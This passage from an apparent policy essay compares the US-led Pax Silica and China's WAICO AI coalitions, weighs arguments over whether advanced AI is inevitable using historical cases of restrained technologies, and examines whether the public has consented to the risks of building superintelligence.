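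Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed the coalition, told Reuters that membership depends on each country's industrial strengths and companies. A country without mines, factories or money to invest therefore has little to offer. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement that favours growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The United States, which wants light regulation at home, is thus seeking foreign support for that approach.

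On 15 November, a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies, ports, power supplies and data networks from unnamed "hostile actors", and to set up working groups. They also adopted Trump's term "super intelligence", noting in a footnote that for some of them it means artificial intelligence.

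Signing did not exempt Singapore from the chip rules that the United States issued a day later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, as well as to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. They also need one for any foreign data centre that might supply a lot of computing power to companies from restricted countries. Washington added these requirements because Chinese companies were renting chips in South-East Asia that they could not buy. The same rules repealed Biden's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which had sorted the world into three tiers with different access to American chips.

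The Action Plan's proposal to export complete AI systems has become the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer packages to foreign buyers. Groups submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and in November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that 19 companies lead the 33 groups, and that being chosen brings government support but no contract. The support includes faster reviews of export licences and help from American officials to find buyers. The packages can't include Chinese companies or technologies, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

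Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the US government might simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If it does, the programme will bring few new countries to the American side.

### What Beijing offers

China's most attractive offer is its free open-weight models, which a government can adapt to local languages and keep running even if relations with Beijing sour. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China wants these models to become the world's default, especially in poorer countries, where price matters more than a slightly better test score. But she doubts that Chinese developers can afford to give models away indefinitely, since they earn little from them. Countries that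 adopt these models therefore have no guarantee that they will get later ones.

Beijing has less to offer in hardware because China is short of advanced chips itself. Huawei has still expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. Training is easier to provide, and Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports.

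The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is meant to bring such efforts together. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Besides China, they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the agreement had 38 signatories, and China had become the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

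Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the organisation's terms. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and any state may apply to join. Members are to share technology, coordinate standards and support open-source development. A council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend, so if all 38 signatories join, 18 votes could be enough to pass a decision. A member can leave with a year's notice.

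The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says that both Russia's acceptance and the agreement itself took effect on 26 November. Magliveras worries that an organisation with so few full members could become little more than a deal between two countries.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
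| Legal form | Declaration, apparently not binding | Treaty |
| Signatories | 25 (August 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| Who can join | Partners the United States trusts, chosen for their industries | Any state the council approves |
| Main subject | Supply chains for AI | Access to civilian AI, training and common standards |

Experts disagree about what WAICO is for. Veronika Blablová, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, expects China to use it to make state control of information seem normal, though he thinks China's bid for leadership is still mostly aspirational.

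### Overlapping memberships

Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO and, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), also a member of Pax Silica. During the Cold War, a country could not belong to both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. India joined Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO, but it also belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO, but China has invited the European Commission, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that in November the Chinese ambassador in Washington invited the United States as well.

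The word "bloc" therefore describes the membership lists poorly. It fits the supply of advanced chips better, because the US government decides who may buy them and can require buyers to keep them from China. It fits AI models least, since a country can download a Chinese model and also subscribe to an American one.

### Where allies depart from Washington

The EU belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Its AI Act of 2024 is the kind of law the Trump administration dislikes. The act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them, and it requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. American companies with European customers must comply even if they operate only from the United States.

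Europe is also trying to depend less on American technology. In 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. But most of those chips would come from American companies, so Europe would still rely on American suppliers. Europe also loses researchers to American companies, which pay far more. The Commission has set aside €500 million to attract researchers to Europe, according to Späth.

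The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea matter because American AI depends on them too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Japanese companies dominate the markets for several chemicals and tools that chip factories need, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory in AI chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some older equipment under American pressure. But ASML kept selling other machines to China, and those sales brought in more than a third of its revenue in 2024. The Korean companies have large factories in China that need American equipment, so Washington can limit what they make there and Beijing can disrupt their business there.

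The Gulf states have money and energy and deal with both sides. Varghese reported in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* that the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026 while seeking advanced American chips for a huge data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. Four months earlier, a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 had released K2 Think, a model they built from Alibaba's Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras.

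### Managed dependency

Späth calls this kind of arrangement managed dependency. He defines AI sovereignty as control over every layer of the technology, from chips and data to models and researchers, and thinks no state except the United States and China can realistically achieve it. Other governments can still choose whom to rely on, use more than one supplier, and negotiate the terms.

How much these countries can negotiate depends on which layer of the AI supply chain they are buying from. Several companies sell computing power, so a buyer can make them compete for its business. But a chipmaker that needs ASML's best machines must accept the terms set by the company and the governments that control its exports, or do without. For example, a health service that runs a Chinese open-weight model on American chips could replace the model within weeks, but if it lost access to the chips, it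 might find no other supplier.

Späth is fairly optimistic, because most governments don't need the best model and open-weight models have so far stayed close behind it. But he warns that this may not last. If American companies stop distillation, countries that planned to use free copies of the best models could be left without them.

### The options and their leverage

Joining a camp suits a country that has something scarce to offer. Japan can expect the United States to listen because American chip companies need Japanese suppliers. The Philippines is offering land, including a 4,000-acre industrial hub at New Clark City. As of mid-November, it had not signed the framework agreement, and the project was controversial because it might damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing*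 (2026). A country offering land has the most leverage before it signs, because it can't easily move the hub afterwards.

Buying from both sides works as long as each side fears losing the customer to the other. That fear is the reason for the American export programme, so even a small country benefits from it. But the seller can attach conditions, and a small country will find it harder than India to refuse them. Kapoor and Saad describe India's position as a conundrum, because the country worries about dependence but has not yet developed sovereign AI capabilities.

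Several countries could reduce that dependence by pooling their data, researchers and public computers to make models for languages that large companies neglect. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, saw India's AI summit in February as a chance for developing countries to try new ways of working together. Leaders there agreed on a "Trusted AI Commons" and a network of scientific institutions, but CircleID objected that these were voluntary and far too weak to rebalance the race. Countries that pooled their resources would still have to buy chips. Their best bargaining tool may be data, since Späth reports that technology companies increasingly want local data from Africa, Latin America and South Asia.

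Other states could also press the two leaders to accept limits. At the Indian summit, Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Devex, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down". The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, is a forum for such demands. But Magliveras points out that neither the dialogue nor the UN's new scientific panel can make binding law.

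The chip suppliers have a stronger means of pressure. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sold chipmaking machines, memory and chips only to countries that let inspectors into their largest data centres, neither superpower could expand its computing power for long without agreeing. No other group of states could put as much pressure on both superpowers, and the most populous ones have little leverage at all. But it is very hard to imagine the four suppliers doing this, because they all rely on American military protection and their companies would lose enormous sales.

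### Monopoly and proliferation

States without nuclear weapons made a bargain of this kind in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. They agreed not to acquire the weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads more than half a century later.

Some people fear that even a successful deal between the United States and China to make the race safer could shut everyone else out. If the two countries built superintelligence first, they might agree to stop anyone else from building it, by force if necessary. People with this fear consider such a deal worse than a ban on bombs, which leaves a country free to develop its medicine and industry. If superintelligence did most of the world's research, a country that was not allowed to build it could make new discoveries only on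 the owners' terms. At WAICO's first summit, Iranian officials called for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

The reply is that spreading the technology widely could be more dangerous than leaving it with two countries. Each additional developer might lose control of its system, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors also make each developer less careful. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable Western ones. People in a country with no AI industry would suffer from a catastrophe even if it began elsewhere, so they too have a reason to want fewer superintelligence projects.

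Both sides could accept a world in which few countries build the most powerful systems and all countries may use them. Companies can already provide such access by running a model on their own computers and letting foreigners use it over the internet. Unlike an open-weight release, this lets them withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, but a government can use the same power to cut other countries off. In 2026, foreigners' access to Anthropic's models briefly depended on American export licences, and Blablová thinks such sudden changes make China look like the more predictable partner. Other countries would therefore need a guarantee of access that neither superpower could cancel alone. Pax Silica can't provide one because its declaration isn't binding, and WAICO can't because the United States isn't a member.

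## The claim that AI is inevitable

Other countries can press Washington and Beijing for limits only if someone can still change AI's course. Many people who build AI doubt that anyone can. If they are right that advanced AI is inevitable, asking the public to consent to it is pointless. Their belief is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and social choices can barely alter it.

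### What "inevitable" can mean

People use the word for at least four different claims:

1. Advanced AI is possible.
2. Someone will build it eventually.
3. It will come soon and in its present form, as huge general-purpose models that a few companies own.
4. Nothing anyone does can change this.

The human brain is good evidence that advanced AI is possible, since it is a physical object that thinks. It is also plausible that someone will build such AI eventually, because only one attempt has to succeed and there is no time limit. But even if advanced AI is inevitable eventually, it may not be inevitable soon.

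Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence. The chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If laws and treaties cut the yearly chance to 2%, the ten-year chance falls to 18%, but the chance over two centuries is still 98%. Superintelligence is almost certain to arrive eventually in both cases, but the chance that it has arrived reaches 50% after about three years in the first case and 34 years in the second.

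Forecasts suggest that advanced AI is coming soon. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many people now expect AGI within a decade. But the survey asked the experts to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Their answers show what they expect if people keep building AI, so they can't show that people are unable to stop or slow down.

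### "If we stop, they will build it"

The race framing seems to close this gap. If China will build superintelligence whatever Americans do, then American restraint changes only who builds it.

The argument rests on the assumption that the rival wants the same system, can build it without the leader's help, would carry on if the leader stopped, and would finish soon enough to make the delay worthless. China's published plans, its shortage of chips and its use of American models are all reasons to doubt this.

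Even if China would continue developing AI if only the United States stopped, it might agree to stop if both countries did. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, published by the state-run Global Times, insists that China won't give up its right to develop advanced technology but accepts the principle of limits on both sides. Each government may refuse to stop because it correctly expects the other to continue, yet the two could still agree to stop together.

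Racing a rival who is certain to continue may still be unwise. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the contest to chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who knows the other will never swerve has an excellent reason to swerve. The comparison is imperfect, because a country that stops building AI can still suffer from a disaster its rival causes. But if two racers are much more dangerous than one, the rival's determination can be a reason to hold back.

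### The case for determinism

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, don't base their claim that AI is inevitable on competition with China alone. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

Barnett and colleagues begin their argument with the "tech tree", the order in which each invention makes others possible. Nobody designed this order, and when the conditions for an invention are in place, several people often make it around the same time. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Barnett and colleagues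 estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Whole societies converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet, like the Spanish, they had irrigation, cities with street grids, taxes and a professional army.

Barnett and colleagues' next argument is about incentives. They accept that regulation has held back nuclear power, but say this was possible only because coal, gas and dams can also produce electricity. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else can do what those weapons do, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain likewise failed to keep its industrial machines from reaching other countries in the early 19th century, and the United States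 failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI could do almost any job, so a country that refused it would soon be much poorer and weaker than the rest.

They also think that AI will replace workers, not just help them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Companies that use the robots would drive those that don't out of business.

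Falling costs make the technology even harder to contain, because any ban would have to cover smaller and smaller projects. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $16 million four years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

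The argument from falling costs is a serious one about how AI spreads, but it is weaker as a case that someone must build the most powerful systems in the first place. Costs fall for abilities that already exist. Someone has to pay to develop those abilities first, and that takes enormous data centres, which governments can find and regulate.

Simultaneous inventions have a similar limit as evidence. They show that the world would have had telephones without Bell, but Bell and Gray lived under the same patent law and hoped to sell to the same customers. Their case is good evidence that one inventor rarely matters, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a whole society, or every country with the means, decides against an invention. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out anything that could have been invented but wasn't.

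### What historians and critics reply

Historians and sociologists of technology have long argued that social choices shape which machines people use. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of the refrigerator, which could have run on gas. Gas refrigerators had no motor to hum or break down, and Americans could buy them from the 1920s. According to the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, they lost mainly because companies such as General Electric had far more money to develop and advertise electric ones.

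The political theorist Langdon Winner took seriously the feeling that technology is out of control, and attributed much of it to people's habit of accepting new machines without discussing how they would change work, power and daily life. He called this habit "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago says that societies often leave useful inventions unused. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but built no carts or wheelbarrows, although they had plenty of loads to carry. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull them, but Drago answers that people could have pushed the carts.

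Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of narrowing their claim. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later say this only of technologies that offer a quick, overwhelming advantage. If nobody builds something, they can reply that its advantage wasn't large enough, so no example could prove them wrong. A fair test would require estimating the advantage before anyone knew whether people would resist it.

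In one of the historians' examples, Americans chose between two kinds of refrigerator, but almost nobody chose to have none. Such cases are strong evidence against the claim that AI must take its present form, but weak evidence that the world could do without advanced AI. Technologies that people held back are a better test of whether it could.

### Five technologies that people tried to restrain

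Researchers have begun to collect cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, described a long list of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He has counted about 160 candidates, though many need further study. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for people who could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it might harm others.

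| Technology | Was the incentive as strong as for AI? | Could others detect a violation? | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American supersonic airliners | No | Easily | Yes, for more than 50 years |
| Human reproductive cloning | No | Only through DNA tests or a confession | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| American biological weapons | No, because the country had nuclear weapons | Hardly | In the United States, but not in the Soviet Union |
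| Recombinant DNA | For scientists, perhaps, but not yet for companies or armies | Partly, because the field was small and published its results | The pause lasted seven months and strict rules a few years |
| Nuclear weapons | For armies, but not for companies | Often | Not among the great powers, but in most other countries |

President John F. Kennedy announced an American **supersonic airliner** in June 1963, when Britain and France were already planning Concorde. Supporters warned that America would lose its lead in aviation to Europe and the Soviet Union. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and the possible damage to the atmosphere, and in March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding. The Soviet Union and Europe built their planes, but the Soviet one carried passengers for only seven months and just 14 Concordes entered airline service. The United States lost very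 little by dropping out, so supporters had overestimated the value of winning the race. That makes the case a poor guide to a technology that proves valuable.

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries later banned human reproductive cloning, and no one is known to have cloned a person, although Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018. Law and public disgust helped prevent this, but so did the danger to the child. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Barnett and colleagues add that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They are right that hardly anyone has had much to gain from cloning people. A single scientist broke a similar taboo, as the world learned in 2018 when He Jiankui of China revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls before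 birth.

President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969. They were slow and unpredictable, and America's nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. His advisers also saw that if the United States perfected a cheap weapon of mass destruction, poorer countries could copy it. The 1972 treaty that followed had no inspections, and the Soviet Union built the weapons anyway through its Biopreparat programme, confirming the fear that a rival would build them. The United States still did not lose the Cold War, because its nuclear weapons protected it. A country can sometimes hold back even when its rival cheats, but only if it can survive losing that contest.

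**Recombinant DNA**, the joining of genes from different organisms, alarmed the scientists who invented it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into new kinds of bacteria. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The following year the US government issued binding rules for the research it funded, which it relaxed once the experiments proved safer than people had feared. The pause worked partly because the field was small and depended on public money. The pause also had a clear purpose and an end in sight. By contrast, AI companies already earn large sums, and thousands of people can do AI research.

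Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for anyone who believes in restraint, and Mechanize considers the case decisive. Five great powers had tested them by 1964. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. American pressure and protection, cost, and inspections all contributed to these decisions. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs.

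The great powers also accepted some limits. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the disagreement between Washington and Moscow over a complete ban on nuclear tests could be summed up by the number of inspections a year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets would allow three. They never agreed on a number, so that summer they instead banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground. They also left some weapons unbuilt, including a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

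None of these technologies combined military power with commercial profit as AI does. Maas adds that countries found it easier to abandon projects that took a long time, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. AI companies can sell each new model while they build the next. These differences make a permanent ban on advanced AI much less likely than a ban on cloning. But the nuclear case also counts against full determinism, because governments changed how many countries had the bomb, how they tested it and what kinds they built, despite an enormous military incentive.

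The record may be biased in both directions. People remember the atomic bomb and forget the weapons that nobody made, so they probably underestimate how common restraint is. But a researcher who looks for restraint may also count inventions that failed because they weren't good enough. Maas suggests that early electric cars declined because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars also had poor batteries.

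AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* tries to deal with this problem by estimating what people gave up. It puts the value of geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country has attempted it on a large scale. That incentive is on the scale of AI's, but the whole world would share the benefits of a cooler planet, while a company that builds a better AI model can keep the profits.

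### How the belief can make itself true

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan argues that the industry makes AGI seem inevitable. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, and researchers join the companies that have the money. Governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Progress then speeds up, which appears to confirm the forecast, while other kinds of AI lack money and talent.

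A prediction can help make itself come true, as happened with computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Manufacturers came to treat the prediction as a timetable. Each invested enough to keep up because it expected its competitors to do the same, and for decades they more or less did. Their shared expectation helped set the pace, within the limits of what physics allowed.

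O'Sullivan also complains that, since the mid-20th century, experts have kept promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. AI's rapid progress in 2026 makes that complaint less convincing, but it doesn't refute his main argument. A forecast can be correct partly because people acted on it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* quotes a similar point from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Allen, that when influential people believe in determinism, their belief has real effects.

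The belief that AI is inevitable influences countries through fear. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) found that over two years, leading AI companies had moved from advertising AI's benefits to describing a contest that one side must lose. Werner, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, thinks such talk could draw China into the race. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, calls the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She prefers to compare AI to the later history of the space race, when diplomacy brought the rivalry under common rules. The United States and the Soviet Union were still racing in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, when they signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit.

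Believing that people can choose doesn't give them the means to do so. If one company decides AI isn't inevitable and stops developing it, competitors may simply hire its staff. Kulveit, who criticises Mechanize from an AI safety perspective, accepts that humanity is not very good at coordinating at present. But he thinks it could improve, and that Barnett and colleagues wrongly treat today's level of coordination as permanent.

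Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago argues that the company wouldn't need to recruit anyone if full automation were certain. He compares its founders to Karl Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and also wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. One could reasonably reply that someone can think an outcome is certain and still want it sooner, but anyone who says this accepts that people can affect when it comes.

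### Delay and redirection

Barnett and colleagues admit that bans can delay a technology. They oppose delay because automated research could produce cures that greatly extend billions of people's lives. They therefore agree with their critics that people have a choice about timing and that timing matters a great deal, but they disagree about whether a delay would do more good than harm.

A person with an incurable disease may have good reason to want AI quickly, while someone who fears losing control of it would want more time for safety research, which pacing is meant to provide. A delay helps little if nobody uses it, but safety research can be far more useful before a dangerous system exists than after. If superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without limits and in 2040 with them, the limits would not prevent it but would give people ten more years to prepare.

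Choices can also affect which kinds of AI come first. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, note that early decisions about whether to build an AI system shape what eventually reaches the public, though researchers have given them little attention. Drago uses renewable energy as his model for redirecting AI development. Solar and wind power cost more than coal for years, but governments subsidised them until they could compete on price. He wants investors and engineers to give similar early support to AI that makes workers more productive now, while ordinary people still have wages to spend on it.

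Mechanize's example of cleaning robots is a strong objection to redirecting AI toward tools that workers use. Solar panels succeeded because they eventually became cheap, but a tool that needs a worker may never be as cheap as a machine that doesn't. The redirection might then last only as long as the subsidies or laws that supported it.

Even if people can't change the technology itself, they can still decide who controls it. Aluminium is one of Mechanize's best examples of an inevitable invention. Hall's process made Alcoa the dominant producer in the United States for half a century. After the Second World War, the government sold Reynolds and Kaiser, Alcoa's new competitors, many of the aluminium plants it had built. They used the same process, but Alcoa no longer controlled the market.

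## What public consent would mean and whether it was given

People can still influence how soon advanced AI arrives, what form it takes and who controls it. Critics of the race object that only a few people have that influence. Tristan Harris, who campaigns against harmful technology, said on a podcast that about six people were deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. Steven Boykey Sidley, who quotes him in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, wants to put AI to a vote but has no idea what question voters should be asked.

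The objection is easier to test as an argument in four steps:

1. Building ever more powerful AI imposes serious risks and changes on everyone.
2. Imposing them requires the consent of the people they affect, or authorisation by institutions accountable to those people.
3. Neither the people nor such institutions have given it.
4. The present course is therefore illegitimate, whatever its benefits.

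The conclusion is about who has the right to decide, not whether the decision is wise. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her even if the operation saves her life. Conversely, voters could authorise a reckless race. A supporter of the race could therefore accept the whole argument and seek the public's permission.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the driver asks the passengers whether to try. A new AI model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also endanger eight billion people. Nobody knows the odds, and the company doesn't ask those people whether to take the risk.

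### Five kinds of consent

Whether people have consented depends on what counts as consent. An employer might require an insurance clerk in Ohio to use a chatbot, while a farmer in Malawi might never have used AI.

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient understands the risks of a treatment and agrees to it freely. Someone in a medical trial can also withdraw. Neither the clerk nor the farmer has given this kind of consent to the development of superintelligence. Nobody explained the risks to them, and developers don't know how large the risks are. They can't withdraw either, because an AI that nobody controls would be as dangerous to people who avoid chatbots as to people who use them.

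Tacit consent is agreement that people show by their actions. John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who enjoys the protection of a government tacitly agrees to obey it, even a traveller on its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. The clerk is somewhat better off, because she could look for another job, though her next employer might have the same rule. The farmer has done nothing that anyone could interpret as agreement. Even if he had, he couldn't escape a worldwide catastrophe by moving to another country.

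Some people say that the public consents to AI by using it. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. In *Objection 1*, part of an essay for the news site Vox, Samuel (2024) replies that consent must be informed and free. Many users know little about AI's downsides, and some use technology only because avoiding it would harm their careers. Samuel, for example, would rather not be on X but thinks journalists need it. The clerk is even less free to choose, since she may lose her job if she refuses to use AI.

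Even an enthusiastic user has agreed to much less than the companies intend to build. Samuel distinguishes tools for particular tasks, such as translation, from the attempt to build a machine that outperforms people in general. Someone who pays for a chatbot, knowing that the money helps fund superintelligence, bears some responsibility for the result but can't accept the risk on behalf of the farmer.

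Hypothetical consent is the agreement that reasonable people would give under fair conditions. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. If people choosing this way would decide to develop advanced AI, one might argue that people who were never asked have no reasonable complaint.

The difficulty is that the people in this thought experiment wouldn't all treat risk in the same way, as the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). Suppose that life without advanced AI is worth 50 to everyone, life with successful AI is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, someone who wants the best average result would go ahead, because 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is more than 50. Someone who cares only about the worst possible result would refuse,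 because 50 is better than 0. Both attitudes have serious defenders, so the thought experiment doesn't settle what the clerk and the farmer would accept. Many philosophers also doubt that an agreement nobody made can bind anyone.

Authorisation is permission that accountable institutions give on people's behalf. A person who disagrees with a law can still have reason to accept it, because she had an equal vote and can try to change it later. The clerk can help vote out the president and her member of Congress. The farmer can vote only for a government that has no power over American or Chinese AI companies. American institutions could therefore authorise the race on the clerk's behalf but not on the farmer's.

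### How serious the risks must be

Some critics of the AI industry doubt the claim that AI endangers everyone. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. The cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies protect themselves by constantly talking about possible future dangers.

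That is a good reason not to rely on the companies' warnings, but other people give similar ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, though nobody can test this estimate. Hansson reports that most proposed limits for acceptable risks of death are between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that few are above one in 10,000. If the experts' estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be about one in 1,000, which exceeds these limits.

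The public's consent is still needed when the risk is uncertain. Hansson describes a woman who has carefully checked a revolver and says she knows it is empty. If someone then points it at her head and asks to pull the trigger, she can reasonably refuse. People are entitled to more proof when more is at stake. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) therefore treats precaution as a rule about who must supply proof, without concluding that governments should ban AGI. Häggström likewise thinks developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

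Scientists have taken a chance with everyone's lives at least once already. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but the report on their calculations called further work "highly desirable". They went ahead with the test and their conclusion was correct, but nobody outside the project had a chance to decide whether it was good enough to justify the risk.

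People also differ about how much risk is worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases would be

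1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which passes 50% at the 35th release. Real risks are not independent, because each safe release is some evidence about the next. Even so, permission to release one model isn't permission to release all its successors. And nobody has explained why Aaronson's figure, or anyone else's, should apply to the farmer.

The first step of the argument doesn't depend only on the risk of extinction. Häggström expects even successful AI to disrupt every part of the labour market. Lazar and Pascal argue in *AGI and Democracy* (2023), a paper for Harvard's Ash Center, that even perfectly controllable AGI could end democracy. If AGI were better than people at making and enforcing rules, people would be tempted to let it run schools, workplaces and public agencies, and eventually to let it decide what society should aim for. These changes are serious enough that the public should have some say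 in them, but they are easier than extinction to compare with the effects of earlier inventions.

### Vetoes, cars and the cost of waiting

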